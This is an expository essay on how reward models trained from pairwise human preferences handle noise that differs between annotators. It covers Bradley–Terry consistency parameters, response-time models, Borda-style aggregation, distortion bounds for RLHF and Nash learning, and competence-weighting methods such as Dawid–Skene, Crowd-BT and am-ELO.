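Pooled data add a further source of confusion. As with the annotators' 73% agreement rate, noisy individuals and people with fixed but different tastes can produce the same figures. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives an example from an experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If all of them shared one reward function and followed the Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures would imply 88% for the last. It would be easy to conclude that people find chocolate hard to compare with fruit. But Si shows that four groups with fixed rankings reproduce all three figures exactly:

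- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks.
- 23% rank fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
- 16% rank fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3% rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's.

Nobody in this population makes an error. Si tested the two explanations on this experiment and on another about which images look alike. In both, differences between people explained the patterns better than the difficulty of the comparisons did. The results show that pooled choices can look erratic even when each person chooses consistently, though they don't prove that the participants were free of noise.

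A model with one β per person can still mistake a hard comparison for a weak preference. Si gives the example of health insurance plans that differ in cost, coverage and choice of doctors. One plan may be much better for a person who picks it only slightly more than half the time because the comparison is hard, and the model would infer a small gap. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows more generally that if attention to the reward can vary from pair to pair, any reward function that ranks the more often chosen option higher in each pair can fit the data perfectly. The ratios that could be recovered earlier therefore no longer can be. The paper also allows for defaults, which pull people towards an option regardless of its reward, and then even the ranking can't be inferred reliably. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help.

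Noise can also make stable preferences look unstable. Psychologists and economists have long compared choices with valuations. In a choice, a person might pick between a certain $14 and a 50% chance of $30. In a valuation, they state the certain sum they value as much as the gamble. People tend to look more cautious in choices than in valuations, and many researchers concluded from this that people have no stable preferences to measure.

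O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) re-examined that conclusion in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. Someone with one fixed preference for the safe option might express it 90% of the time in choices and 60% in valuations, simply because valuations are noisier. The researchers worked out which pairs of percentages a population of such people could produce, then checked 323 earlier experiments and another 424 that collected both measures from the same people. Even under their strictest assumptions, they could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of the first set and 12% of the second.

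Linking each person's choices to that person's own valuations gave a more powerful test. Assuming that preferences and noise both follow bell curves, the researchers rejected the hypothesis that preferences were stable in about 80% of 84 groups of data, though choices looked more cautious in only about half the groups. They caution that a rejection may reflect a wrong assumption about noise instead of an unstable preference. A developer who labels annotators inconsistent because their ratings and choices disagree may be making the same kind of wrong assumption.

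### Calibrating on a known reward

If an experimenter tells people what to aim for, the experimenter knows the reward and can estimate β from their choices. Kaufmann and colleagues note in their survey that β is not identifiable without such a calibration reward.

Ghosal and colleagues used this method for the learner that estimated β in their grid worlds. They gave each simulated person four randomly chosen reward functions and asked for feedback five times on each. They then picked the β that made those twenty responses most likely, and used it to interpret five responses about a reward the learner didn't know. They repeated this for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which the person decides when to halt a robot. With twenty calibration responses, the learner did nearly as well as the one that knew the true β.

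The researchers also simulated people who made systematic errors. Some were short-sighted, some attended mainly to the most intense moments, and some were optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Estimating β helped with the first two biases, though the learner often still did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. It didn't help with optimism. For the optimists and pessimists, the best-fitting β also varied considerably between assigned rewards, so a β estimated for one reward was a poor guide to the β for another.

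A user study followed, with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the controls sometimes slip. To infer each reward, they estimated β from the person's feedback on the other four. This worked better than the default for demonstrations and no worse for comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request.

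Seven people are too few to show how much β varies in a population, but the design raises a bigger problem for value learning. The experimenters assigned every reward, including the one the learner had to infer, so the study tested whether skill at one assigned goal predicts skill at another. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration assumes one can "incept" a reward function into a person's head. They say this has worked well in settings such as driving simulators but may be difficult elsewhere.

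The abilities people need to follow an assigned goal have little to do with how firmly they hold their own values. An annotator asked to score answers by a rubric, with three points for accuracy and one for brevity, has to understand the rubric, remember it and do some arithmetic. Someone who is bad at this may still know exactly which answers they find insulting, and someone who applies the rubric perfectly may have no settled view about style. Si describes a similar method for lotteries, in which researchers ask people which lottery has the higher expected value instead of which they would choose. The error rate shows how hard the calculation is, but not how firmly people hold their attitudes to risk.

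Calibration also brings back the original ambiguity. Suppose Dana's measured β on the rubric is 4 and Eli's is 1. Dana may be more careful, or she may care four times as much about the points because she needs the bonus that comes with them. If the bonus explains the difference and her noise is the same as Eli's, World 1 is correct. A developer who applied the measured β to Dana's own values would instead infer World 2 and pick y. To avoid this error, the developer must know whether a point matters equally to both people, which is the kind of comparison calibration was meant to supply.

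Ghosal and colleagues mention that a learner could instead estimate β while a person pursues an unknown reward, by averaging over the rewards the person might have. This removes the artificial goal, but the scale of the rewards then comes from the prior. If everyone's rewards are about equally large under the prior, the learner will interpret weak-looking preferences largely as noise.

### Response times

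People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the time they take may reveal something that the choice does not. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward gap r, with random fluctuations along the way. The person chooses x when the evidence reaches +a and y when it reaches −a. A higher barrier a means a more cautious person, who waits for more evidence. The model gives

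P(x over y) = σ(2a × r)

average time = a × tanh(a × r) / r

where tanh is another S-shaped curve, running from −1 to 1. The choice formula is Bradley–Terry with β = 2a, so consistency here comes from caution.

Dana's choices are the same in both worlds, but the time formula gives different decision times. In World 1, where a = 0.5 and r = 0.8, her average decision takes 0.24 of the model's time units. In World 2, where a = 2 and r = 0.2, it takes 3.8 units, 16 times as long. The developer could therefore time her decisions to tell whether she feels strongly or deliberates at length.

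This works because the model sets the size of the random fluctuations to 1. If that size can differ between people, multiplying Dana's gap, barrier and fluctuations by the same number leaves her choices and response times unchanged. Setting it to 1 for both Dana and Eli assumes that their thinking is equally noisy, measured in a common unit of reward. Response times can therefore separate strength of preference from caution, but comparing strength between people still requires an assumption about the unit.

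Sawarni and colleagues instead assume that all users share one reward function, and aim to learn it from fewer choices. Response times help most where choices are nearly certain, because those choices reveal little about the size of the gap, while decisions keep getting faster as the gap grows. The main analysis treats *a* as known. When *a* is unknown, the method learns *r*/*a*. If people differ in caution, fitting each person separately this way would make cautious people's preferences look weaker than they are.

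Real response times also depend on reading speed, interruptions and the length of the text. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) handles this by comparing times only within similar groups of decisions, such as those of a single annotator. If one person takes 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 seconds over another, the method treats the first preference as stronger. In simulations where each group had its own speed, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a standard Bradley–Terry model. But comparisons within one annotator rank only that person's preferences, so they don't show whether Dana's preferences are stronger than Eli's.

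### Repeated questions and stated strength

Asking each person the same question several times shows whether a pooled share such as 60% comes from noisy individuals or from a split between people with fixed tastes, so it would settle the snack example. Si notes that such data are rarely available, since each person would have to choose between every pair many times. The estimates also improve slowly. After 20 repetitions, Dana's share of 69% would still have a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

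Repeating the choice can't distinguish the two worlds, however, because Dana picks x 69% of the time in both. With more repetitions, we would estimate each person's product more accurately, but we still couldn't work out its separate factors.

Asking people how sure they are doesn't separate strength of preference from care. A perfectly self-aware Dana would say she is 69% sure of choosing x again, whether she has a strong preference and takes little care or has a weak preference and takes great care. Her answer reflects only the product of the two, which her choices already show. Asking how much better x is comes closer to measuring the gap in value, but the answer needs a unit.

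*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) explains why a shared rating scale doesn't make annotators' scores comparable. On a scale from 0 to 100, one annotator may score everything between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. The paper suggests that the problem may be smaller in machine translation, where showing everyone the same "correct" and "incorrect" translations could fix both ends of the scale. That is plausible for a task with right answers, but much less so for judging necklaces or ways to discipline a pet. *ResponseRank* adds that asking people how strong their preferences are takes extra effort, and that people can find their own preferences hard to judge.

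Mathematically, a few fixed points are enough to set the scale that choices leave open. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that known margins between answers, in fixed units, can reveal this scale. Fang and colleagues use two quality thresholds. If an answer passes as "acceptable" 84% of the time and as "excellent" 16% of the time, its average reward lies midway between the thresholds, and its spread is half the distance between them. Repeating this for other answers puts them all on the same scale.

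Fang and colleagues took these labels from existing reward models and from language models acting as judges, not from the annotators. The method could compare Dana's and Eli's rewards using their own labels only if both meant the same amount of value by "acceptable" and "excellent". A demanding annotator and a lenient one would give different labels to answers they valued equally.

### Erring low in a group

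When no remedy gives a trustworthy β, Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low. But in a pooled model, a low guess for one person can change which answer wins.

Suppose the developer has a good estimate for Eli but knows little about Dana, and so sets b = 1 for him and b = 0.5 for her. With the same labels, the fitted gap moves from +0.09 to −0.16, and y replaces x as the preferred answer. Any b below about 0.77 for Dana has this effect, even if World 1 is real and x has the higher average reward.

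The people a developer understands least probably include newcomers with few labels and people whom the calibration task didn't suit, perhaps because of its language or interface. If the developer guesses a low b for each of them but not for the others, they lose influence as a group. Lowering b for everyone by the same factor would avoid this, but the system would learn more slowly from people whose consistency is well established.

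Fitting a separate reward for each person can reverse the effect. With plenty of data, the learner divides Dana's product by the b it assumes for her, so a lower b makes her inferred preference larger. Suppose the learner starts with a normal prior for her gap, with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the small-gap approximation, halving the assumed b from 1 to 0.5 lowers the estimated gap from 0.44 to 0.38 if she has given 5 labels. If she has given 100, it raises the estimate from 0.77 to 1.38, so her preference counts for almost twice as much in the average.

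## What one shared noise level assumes about a group

Separate guesses about each person's consistency can change which answer wins. The usual practice avoids these guesses by using one value of b for everybody. For example, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) lets annotators differ in their rewards but sets the noise to 1 for all of them "for simplicity". In a pooled model, choosing a shared value amounts to choosing a voting rule, although it looks like a way of assuming nothing about individuals. Claiming that the result is good for people on average also requires an assumption about how strongly each of them cares.

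### The voting rule inside a pooled fit

Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons among a fixed set of answers to one request, and the reward model is free to give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues set out a short proof that the fitted scores then rank the answers by Borda score, named after the 18th-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda score is the average share of comparisons it wins:

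Borda(y) = average over z of P(y over z)

Here z is an answer drawn at random from the set, and P(y over z) is the share of all labels on that pair that favour y.

The proof starts from the quantity that training minimises, the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). At the minimum, a tiny change to any one score leaves this average unchanged, so its slope is zero. For answer y, that first-order condition is

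average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)] = 0

The model's predicted win share for y therefore equals the actual share, Borda(y). For an answer with reward t, the model predicts a win share of f(t), the average over z of σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every answer and always rises with t. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition to Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later found it independently. These early versions assumed that one set of strengths had produced all the data. The ranking result holds without that assumption, so it also applies when people have different values.

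The same argument works if the modeller gives each person i a separate bᵢ. If everyone labels the same mix of pairs equally often, the slope gains a factor of bᵢ for each person, and the fitted scores rank answers by

Σ bᵢ × Bordaᵢ(y)

where Bordaᵢ(y) is the share of comparisons that y wins in person i's own labels. A shared b makes everyone's win shares count equally.

Real reward models only approximate this because they score all answers with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

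### How consistency changes the score

Erratic people have little influence on this ranking, because their win shares sit near one half whatever they prefer.

An example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. It has three answers, x, y and z, and two equally common types of people, here called P and Q. P's rewards for x, y and z are 6, 1 and 4, and Q's are 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so y has the highest. The table gives each answer's share of wins against the other two when all pairs are equally common. The first two rows use the original example's noise levels, and in the last two, P and Q have different values of β.

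| β of P | β of Q | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54% | 51% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 52% | 53% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 64% | 39% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 40% | 65% | 45% |

At β = 1, the pooled model ranks x first although y has the higher average reward. Q prefers y to x by six units and picks y almost every time, but would also do so if the gap were only four. At β = 0.5, people make more errors, their error rate depends more on the size of the gap, and y ranks first. When only Q is erratic and everyone's values stay the same, y drops to last place.

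Many developers reduce the labels on each pair to a majority verdict before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. With a large panel for each pair, y wins both its contests in the first two rows, though it beats x by only 50.2% to 49.8% when β = 1. The Copeland rule thus ranks the best answer first at either noise level. But differences in consistency still affect the result, since y loses both contests when only Q is erratic. The Copeland rule also treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% one.

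The Borda score also depends on which answers the developer chooses to compare. In the same example with β = 1, suppose x and y are equally common in the data and z is rare. Raising z's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% moves first place from y to x. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why more data won't remove this dependence. When no set of scores can reproduce all the win shares, the fit is the closest match available, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

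Borda scores also tend to favour answers that few people dislike. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. One type strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones, and the last slightly prefers medium. At β = 1 the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons and comes first, although its average reward is 1 and the other two average 1.33. This ranking, which some people would call a reasonable compromise, depends on β as well as on what the readers want. At β = 0.5 the medium summary wins only 48% and comes last.

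To test this on real answers, the researchers used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They divided respondents into Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, and estimated each group's rewards from how often it gave each of four answers. The third answer on the scale had the highest Borda score, although it was no group's first choice, while "not at all likely" had the highest estimated average reward. The averages depend on the assumption that all three groups answered equally carefully, so the survey shows that the two rules can disagree, but not which answer really has the highest average reward.

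### How much average utility a group can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. In their model, each user has their own utilities between 0 and 1, but all users follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β. They measure loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the worst case over all possible groups. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

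Some loss is unavoidable. If each user gives a single comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

D is close to 1 when β is small and grows like β/2 when β is large. Gölz and colleagues suggest β ≈ 4.6 as a plausible value, since a user would then pick their least favourite answer over their favourite in 1% of comparisons. At that value, D is about 2.34.

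The proof of the limit uses a group whose comparisons reveal nothing about which answer is best. With β = 4.6, suppose 10.5% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The remaining users give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.05. When the special answer is compared with any other, the minority picks it 99% of the time and the majority picks it 44% of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons overall. Comparisons between any two of the other answers also split evenly. No method can identify the special answer from such data, even though its average utility is 0.105 and that of each other answer is 0.045.

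Nash learning from human feedback guarantees a distortion no worse than D(β). It looks for a policy (a way of dividing probability among the possible answers) that no other policy beats on average when people compare the two policies' answers, and it does this without reward scores. With only two answers, it picks the one that wins more comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues find that RLHF has worse worst-case guarantees than Nash learning. If nothing limits how far the assistant can drift from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at most D(β)², or about 5.5 at β = 4.6, and for large β its worst case is at least about twice that of Nash learning. If drift is limited, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps the same guarantee. If developers sample the two answers in a pair together instead of independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit in some cases.

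The exponential case requires an unusual mismatch between the answers users compare and the answers the assistant produces. Nearly all the comparisons involve an excellent answer c, but the assistant almost never produces c at the start, and training can't change it enough to fix that. It is effectively left to choose between a, which most users like a little, and b, which a tiny minority loves. Both usually lose to c. But the minority reliably picks b over c, and this can outweigh a's slightly better record against c among everyone else. RLHF then scores b above a, and the assistant produces b.

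In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". They analyse a version that clips rewards, limiting how extreme they can be, and focus on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and those the assistant produces before RLHF. The exponential bound is therefore better evidence about that mismatch than about RLHF in general.

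### Why the guarantee needs a common β

For gaps between 0 and 1, the S-curve σ(β × gap) lies between two straight lines that both start at one half. One is tangent to the curve at a gap of 0, and the other meets the curve again at a gap of 1. D(β) is the ratio of their slopes. If the curve were a straight line, an answer's average win share would rise linearly with its average utility, and D(β) would be 1, meaning no loss.

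This works because the same two lines apply to every user. Someone who picks x over y 95% of the time must then have a larger utility gap between them than someone who picks x 60% of the time. A common β therefore makes error rates a measure of how much people care that can be compared across people. Error-free votes contain no such information. Gölz and colleagues note that with such votes, the worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of answers.

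Assuming one shared noise level means comparing utilities between people, and the guarantee can fail if that comparison is wrong. Suppose 22 of 100 users have β = 3 and prefer x, while the other 78 have β = 0.5 and prefer y. Each user's preferred answer has a utility of 1 for them, and the other has 0. The 22 pick x 95% of the time and the 78 pick it 38% of the time, so x gets 50.4% of the labels. RLHF and Nash learning would both choose x, which gives an average utility of 0.22, when y would give 0.78. The distortion, which is the ratio of the two averages, is about 3.5. If all users had the same β, Nash learning's distortion would be at most 1.66 for β = 3 and 1.02 for β = 0.5.

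Gölz and colleagues state their theorems for a single β, and later work from the same line keeps that assumption. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lists a "common inverse temperature" among its formal assumptions. Its method lets an assistant answer differently depending on which groups a user belongs to, and it gives two guarantees for each group. The first guarantee holds regardless of how people choose, and it says that no single policy would beat the assistant's answers by much in that group's comparisons. The second concerns average utility and requires the common β.

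The proof of the second guarantee deals with one group at a time, so it would still work if β differed between groups, as long as everyone within a group had the same β. Serving groups separately therefore spares the developer from comparing one group's error rates with another's, although differences within a group remain a problem.

Brodkey and colleagues also tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. In the group that did worst, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. They tried several noise levels, but each applied to everyone, and they assumed that a given rating meant the same enjoyment for each person. The results are good evidence that serving groups separately can help, but they don't show what happens when some people are more erratic than others.

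Gölz and colleagues' theorem does imply a weaker guarantee for mixed groups. Let M be the highest β in the group and m the lowest. A user with consistency βᵢ and utilities uᵢ makes the same choices as a user with consistency M and utilities (βᵢ/M) × uᵢ, which still lie between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore applies to the rescaled users, but its guarantee covers the average of βᵢ × uᵢ, which gives more weight to more consistent users. For the plain average, the bound becomes D(M) × M/m. If β ranges from 0.5 to 3, the bound rises from 1.66 for the weighted average to about 9.9 for the plain one. If some users choose completely at random, m is zero and no guarantee remains for the plain average.

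### Why the average, and which average

The results so far take average utility as the goal. Shirali and colleagues argue for this goal by considering what a developer can learn from people's choices. Adding the same number to all of one person's rewards changes none of their choices, so the developer can't know where anyone's zero point is. A sensible rule for combining rewards should therefore rank the answers the same way wherever the zero points are. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, only affine rules do this. An affine rule multiplies each person's reward by a fixed weight, adds up the results and may add a constant.

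Suppose answer x is worth 4 to Ana and 1 to Ben, and answer y is worth 2 to each. A rule that favours the worse-off person by maximising the lowest reward picks y, since its lowest reward is 2 and x's is 1. If we add 5 to both of Ben's rewards, he makes the same choices, but the lowest rewards are now 4 for x and 2 for y, so the rule picks x. The sum of the rewards is one unit higher for x in both cases. The theorem also rules out multiplying people's rewards together, another common way of favouring equal outcomes.

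This argument doesn't determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because unequal ones would need "strong justifications", which is a reasonable moral starting point but not part of the proof.

The proof also depends on a known noise level. If Ben's β is unknown, his rewards could be three times as large, at 3 for x and 6 for y, and the sum would then favour y by 8 to 7. By the standard that ruled out the worst-off rule, the plain average now fails too, and so does any weighted sum that counts both Ana and Ben. Only a rule that follows one person and ignores the other still ranks the answers the same way. The argument for averaging therefore requires a decision about how Ana's units compare with Ben's, and using a shared b settles this by assuming that they are equally consistent.

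Even with a common β, win shares alone can't identify the average. Halpern and colleagues explain that two groups can produce identical shares but have different average rewards, because the S-curve compresses large gaps. If we know who gave each label, two comparisons per person are enough, under some conditions, to recover the mix of preferences in a group. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) reports that decision times can recover the average even when the people are anonymous. All of these methods still need a common unit.

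### The case for using the same b anyway

A shared b is easier to defend as a procedural rule than as a description of people. The argument for the rule is that everyone's labels should get the same treatment, whether or not everyone is equally careful. Elections likewise count a hasty vote and a considered one equally.

The most obvious advantage of a shared b is simplicity. If each annotator had a separate b, a project with a thousand annotators would need a thousand values, and as the two-worlds example showed, the developer can't work these out from choices alone. The size of a shared b doesn't affect the ranking in a pooled fit, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it.

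With a shared b, the developer also doesn't have to decide that a newcomer, or someone working in a second language, deserves less say than a colleague.

The most important advantage of a shared b may be that it limits what a modeller can do, by mistake or on purpose. In the example with types P and Q at β = 1, raising the b assigned to Q by 6% is enough to move first place from x to y. A change that small would be hard to notice in a table of estimates, and the modeller could easily justify it afterwards. With one b for everyone, the modeller can't make this adjustment, and an outsider with the labels can recalculate the Borda scores to check the ranking.

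This protection covers only one of the modeller's choices. The modeller usually also decides which answers to compare, how many labels each annotator gives, and whether to reduce labels to majority verdicts, and any of these choices can change the winner. A shared b also doesn't give people equal influence. In the group of 100, every label had the same weight, and the 22 consistent users still outvoted the other 78. A developer can defend that result by saying that every label counted equally, but needs evidence that people were about equally consistent to claim that it also served the group best on average.

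## Estimating competence without an answer key

A developer who wants to give careful annotators more weight needs to estimate how reliable each one is. Without an answer key to count mistakes against, the developer has to make that estimate from the labels themselves. The usual method is circular. It infers the answers from everyone's labels, infers each annotator's reliability from their agreement with those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

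The circle is less suspect than it sounds. Suppose three people judge many pairs of answers, one answer in each pair really is better, and each person is right with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree at a rate of p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Doubling this and subtracting one gives

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

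Three people form three pairs, which gives three equations for three unknown accuracies. If the first and second person agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%, we can calculate that their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70% without knowing any of the correct answers.

However, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit the same agreement rates, because people who are usually wrong agree with each other just as often. The developer must therefore assume that people are mostly right. The calculation also requires "better" to mean the same thing to all three people.

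### The Dawid–Skene method

The standard method comes from medicine, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient differently. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the patient's true response is unavailable. Applied to annotation, their model assumes that every question has one true answer and gives each annotator a table with the probability of each response for each possible true answer. The table can therefore represent an annotator who rarely approves a bad answer but often rejects a good one.

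The fit starts from a first guess at the answers, usually the majority's, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their responses with the current answers, and estimate how common each answer is overall.
2. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each question. For an answer c, this is proportional to how common c is, multiplied by the probability, for every annotator in turn, that they would respond as they did if c were true.

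The answers remain probabilities throughout. A question with a 70% chance of having answer x counts as 0.7 of such a question in the next round. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", but it is only sure to reach a peak of the likelihood, which may not give the true answers.

If an annotator is equally accurate whichever option is correct, the second step weights their vote using the jury rule's log-odds formula and their estimated competence.

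*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, traces many later methods to this one. Some of them allow for the difficulty of each question. Others assume that everyone's error rates come from a common distribution, which prevents extreme estimates for people who gave few labels. All of them still assume that each question has a single hidden answer, so they have to count any disagreement as somebody's error.

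### How careful dissenters come to look careless

Suppose eight annotators compare many pairs of answers. Five want detail and three want brevity. In 60% of the pairs, the same answer is better by both standards, perhaps because the other contains a mistake. In the remaining 40%, the standards conflict. The five who want detail mistakenly pick against their own standard in 10% of their choices, while the three who want brevity never do.

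The table shows the Dawid–Skene estimates for these people when the method starts from the majority vote, splits ties evenly and uses a single accuracy for each person.

| Round | Estimated accuracy of each of the five | Estimated accuracy of each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 70% |
| 2 | 89% | 63% |
| 3 | 90% | 61% |

The estimates then barely change. The estimated accuracy of the five is correct by their own standard. The three made no errors, but their estimated accuracy is closer to that of random clicking (50%) than to that of the five. Each of the five gets a weight of about 2.2 and each of the three about 0.4, so the three together have less weight than any one of the five.

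The gap grows because the weights and the accuracy estimates reinforce each other. At first the three win about a quarter of the disputed pairs because the five sometimes slip. This still leaves the three with a lower estimated accuracy than the five, so their weight falls. With less weight they win fewer disputed pairs, which lowers their estimated accuracy again. By the fourth round they win about 3%.

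If the standards conflicted in 60% of the pairs instead of 40%, the three would have an accuracy of about 40% and a weight of about −0.4. Their votes would then count against the answers they chose, even on pairs where all eight people want the same answer.

Repeating each question would reverse the ranking, because each of the five would contradict their own earlier answer 18% of the time and the three never would. Such repeats matter because real error is common. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which annotators answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks. But Dawid–Skene compares each person's answers with a consensus that the largest group has done most to shape, and never with that person's own earlier answers.

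### Crowd-BT

In Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, the same idea appears for comparisons, with the aim of predicting "a gold-standard ranking" of items such as documents or images. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each annotator a number η between 0 and 1. With probability η the annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, and otherwise they give the reverse of what it would have produced:

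P(x over y) = η × σ(gap) + (1 − η) × σ(−gap)

At η = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At η = 0.5, the annotator chooses at random, and at η = 0, their answers are systematically reversed.

For small gaps, the probability is close to ½ + (2η − 1) × gap/4, so 2η − 1 plays the same role as b. It can't exceed 1, so Crowd-BT never gives an annotator's labels more weight than labels have in a standard reward model. But it can fall to −1, and then each of the annotator's choices counts fully against the option they picked.

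The fit is again circular, and *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes it as learning the rewards and the competencies in alternation. The estimates become unstable when there are few comparisons. To remedy this, Chen and colleagues suggested adding an imaginary item and an imaginary worker with η = 1, as *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) explains. The imaginary worker compares the imaginary item with every real one and records one win and one loss each time. These extra results pull all the scores towards a common value, so a real item needs several real wins to move far from it.

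Later models replace η with a separate noise level for each person, which is the same parameter as β in the earlier sections. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) says these models perform well because they down-weight an annotator whose comparisons look nearly random, while a reliable one "is given more influence". This is the right policy for finding a gold-standard ranking. But in a group with several standards, an annotator counts as reliable if they agree with whichever standard the fit has settled on.

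### Ability as agreement in am-ELO

This dependence is unusually easy to see in the am-ELO method, because Liu and colleagues state it as a theorem. The method models the probability that an annotator prefers language model i to language model j as P(i over j) = σ(θ × (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)), where R is a model's score and θ is the annotator's ability. The word "ability" comes from the theory of school testing, where an answer key determines which of a student's answers are right. Am-ELO has no answer key, so the fitted ranking has to serve as one.

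At the best fit, a small change in an annotator's θ leaves the likelihood unchanged. Written out, this condition is

Σ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) × vote = Σ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) × σ(θ × (Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

where the sum runs over the annotator's comparisons and the vote is 1 for model i, 0 for model j and ½ for a tie. The right-hand side always rises with θ. If two people have judged the same pairs, the one with the larger left-hand side must therefore have the higher ability. The left-hand side measures how well a person's votes line up with the overall ranking, with more credit for votes between models that are far apart. Liu and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, and they list it among their method's limitations that it mainly captures how well an annotator discriminates between models and how consistent they are with other annotators.

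They tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena between April and June 2023. The full dataset has 33,000 votes from 13,000 IP addresses, but they kept only annotators with at least 50 votes because estimates from fewer votes are unstable. This left 42 annotators and 4,321 votes on 20 models, so the filter removed almost nine-tenths of the votes before the method estimated anyone's ability.

On this data, am-ELO predicted held-out votes slightly better than the same fit with a shared parameter. Its chance of ranking a random win above a random loss was 0.758, compared with 0.750 for the shared-parameter fit. The spread was about 0.007, so this is weak evidence of an improvement on real votes.

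The larger effects came from simulated sabotage, in which Liu and colleagues altered the votes of up to half of the annotators and checked whether the ranking stayed the same. With am-ELO, the ranking's inconsistency fell to about 30% of its level under the usual method. Scores for identifying the altered annotators reached 90% with an exclusion threshold of zero and 95% with a threshold of 0.005. Abilities sum to one in this method, so the average among 42 people is 0.024, about five times the higher threshold.

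Two details limit what these figures show. In the "random" condition, a win always became a tie or a loss. Such votes run against the ranking, so a negative ability is easy to detect. People who really click at random would have abilities scattered around zero, and about half of them would pass a threshold of zero. In another condition, the researchers reversed every decisive vote. We know those votes were sabotage because the researchers planted them, but someone who sincerely prefers what others reject would produce the same data and get the same score.

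### When a vote counts backwards

Suppose the five people who prefer detail and the three who prefer brevity now compare only two models, x, which gives long answers, and y, which gives short ones. Each person picks their favourite 90% of the time. If every label has equal weight, x wins 60% of the votes, a modest lead that reflects a divided group.

am-ELO gives the five a positive θ and the three a negative θ of the same size, so it can fit all the votes perfectly. It assigns x a large lead and counts each of the three's votes for y as further evidence for x, because it treats those votes as mistakes that only a person with reversed judgment would make. The three would therefore have hurt y less by not voting. If they had abandoned their standard and voted at random, their measured ability would have risen from negative to zero.

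Excluding the three annotators is milder than reversing their votes, since it sets b to 0 rather than a negative value, but it still raises x's share of the remaining votes from 60% to 90%. A threshold just above zero would exclude them either way, and the published ranking would not show that more than a third of the annotators preferred y.

Which side counts as reversed depends on a convention, because multiplying every score and every ability by −1 leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. When Liu and colleagues ran the fit from five random starting points without fixing the sign, two runs produced one ranking and three produced the reverse. They solve this by requiring the abilities to sum to one, which they justify by assuming that most annotators label responsibly.

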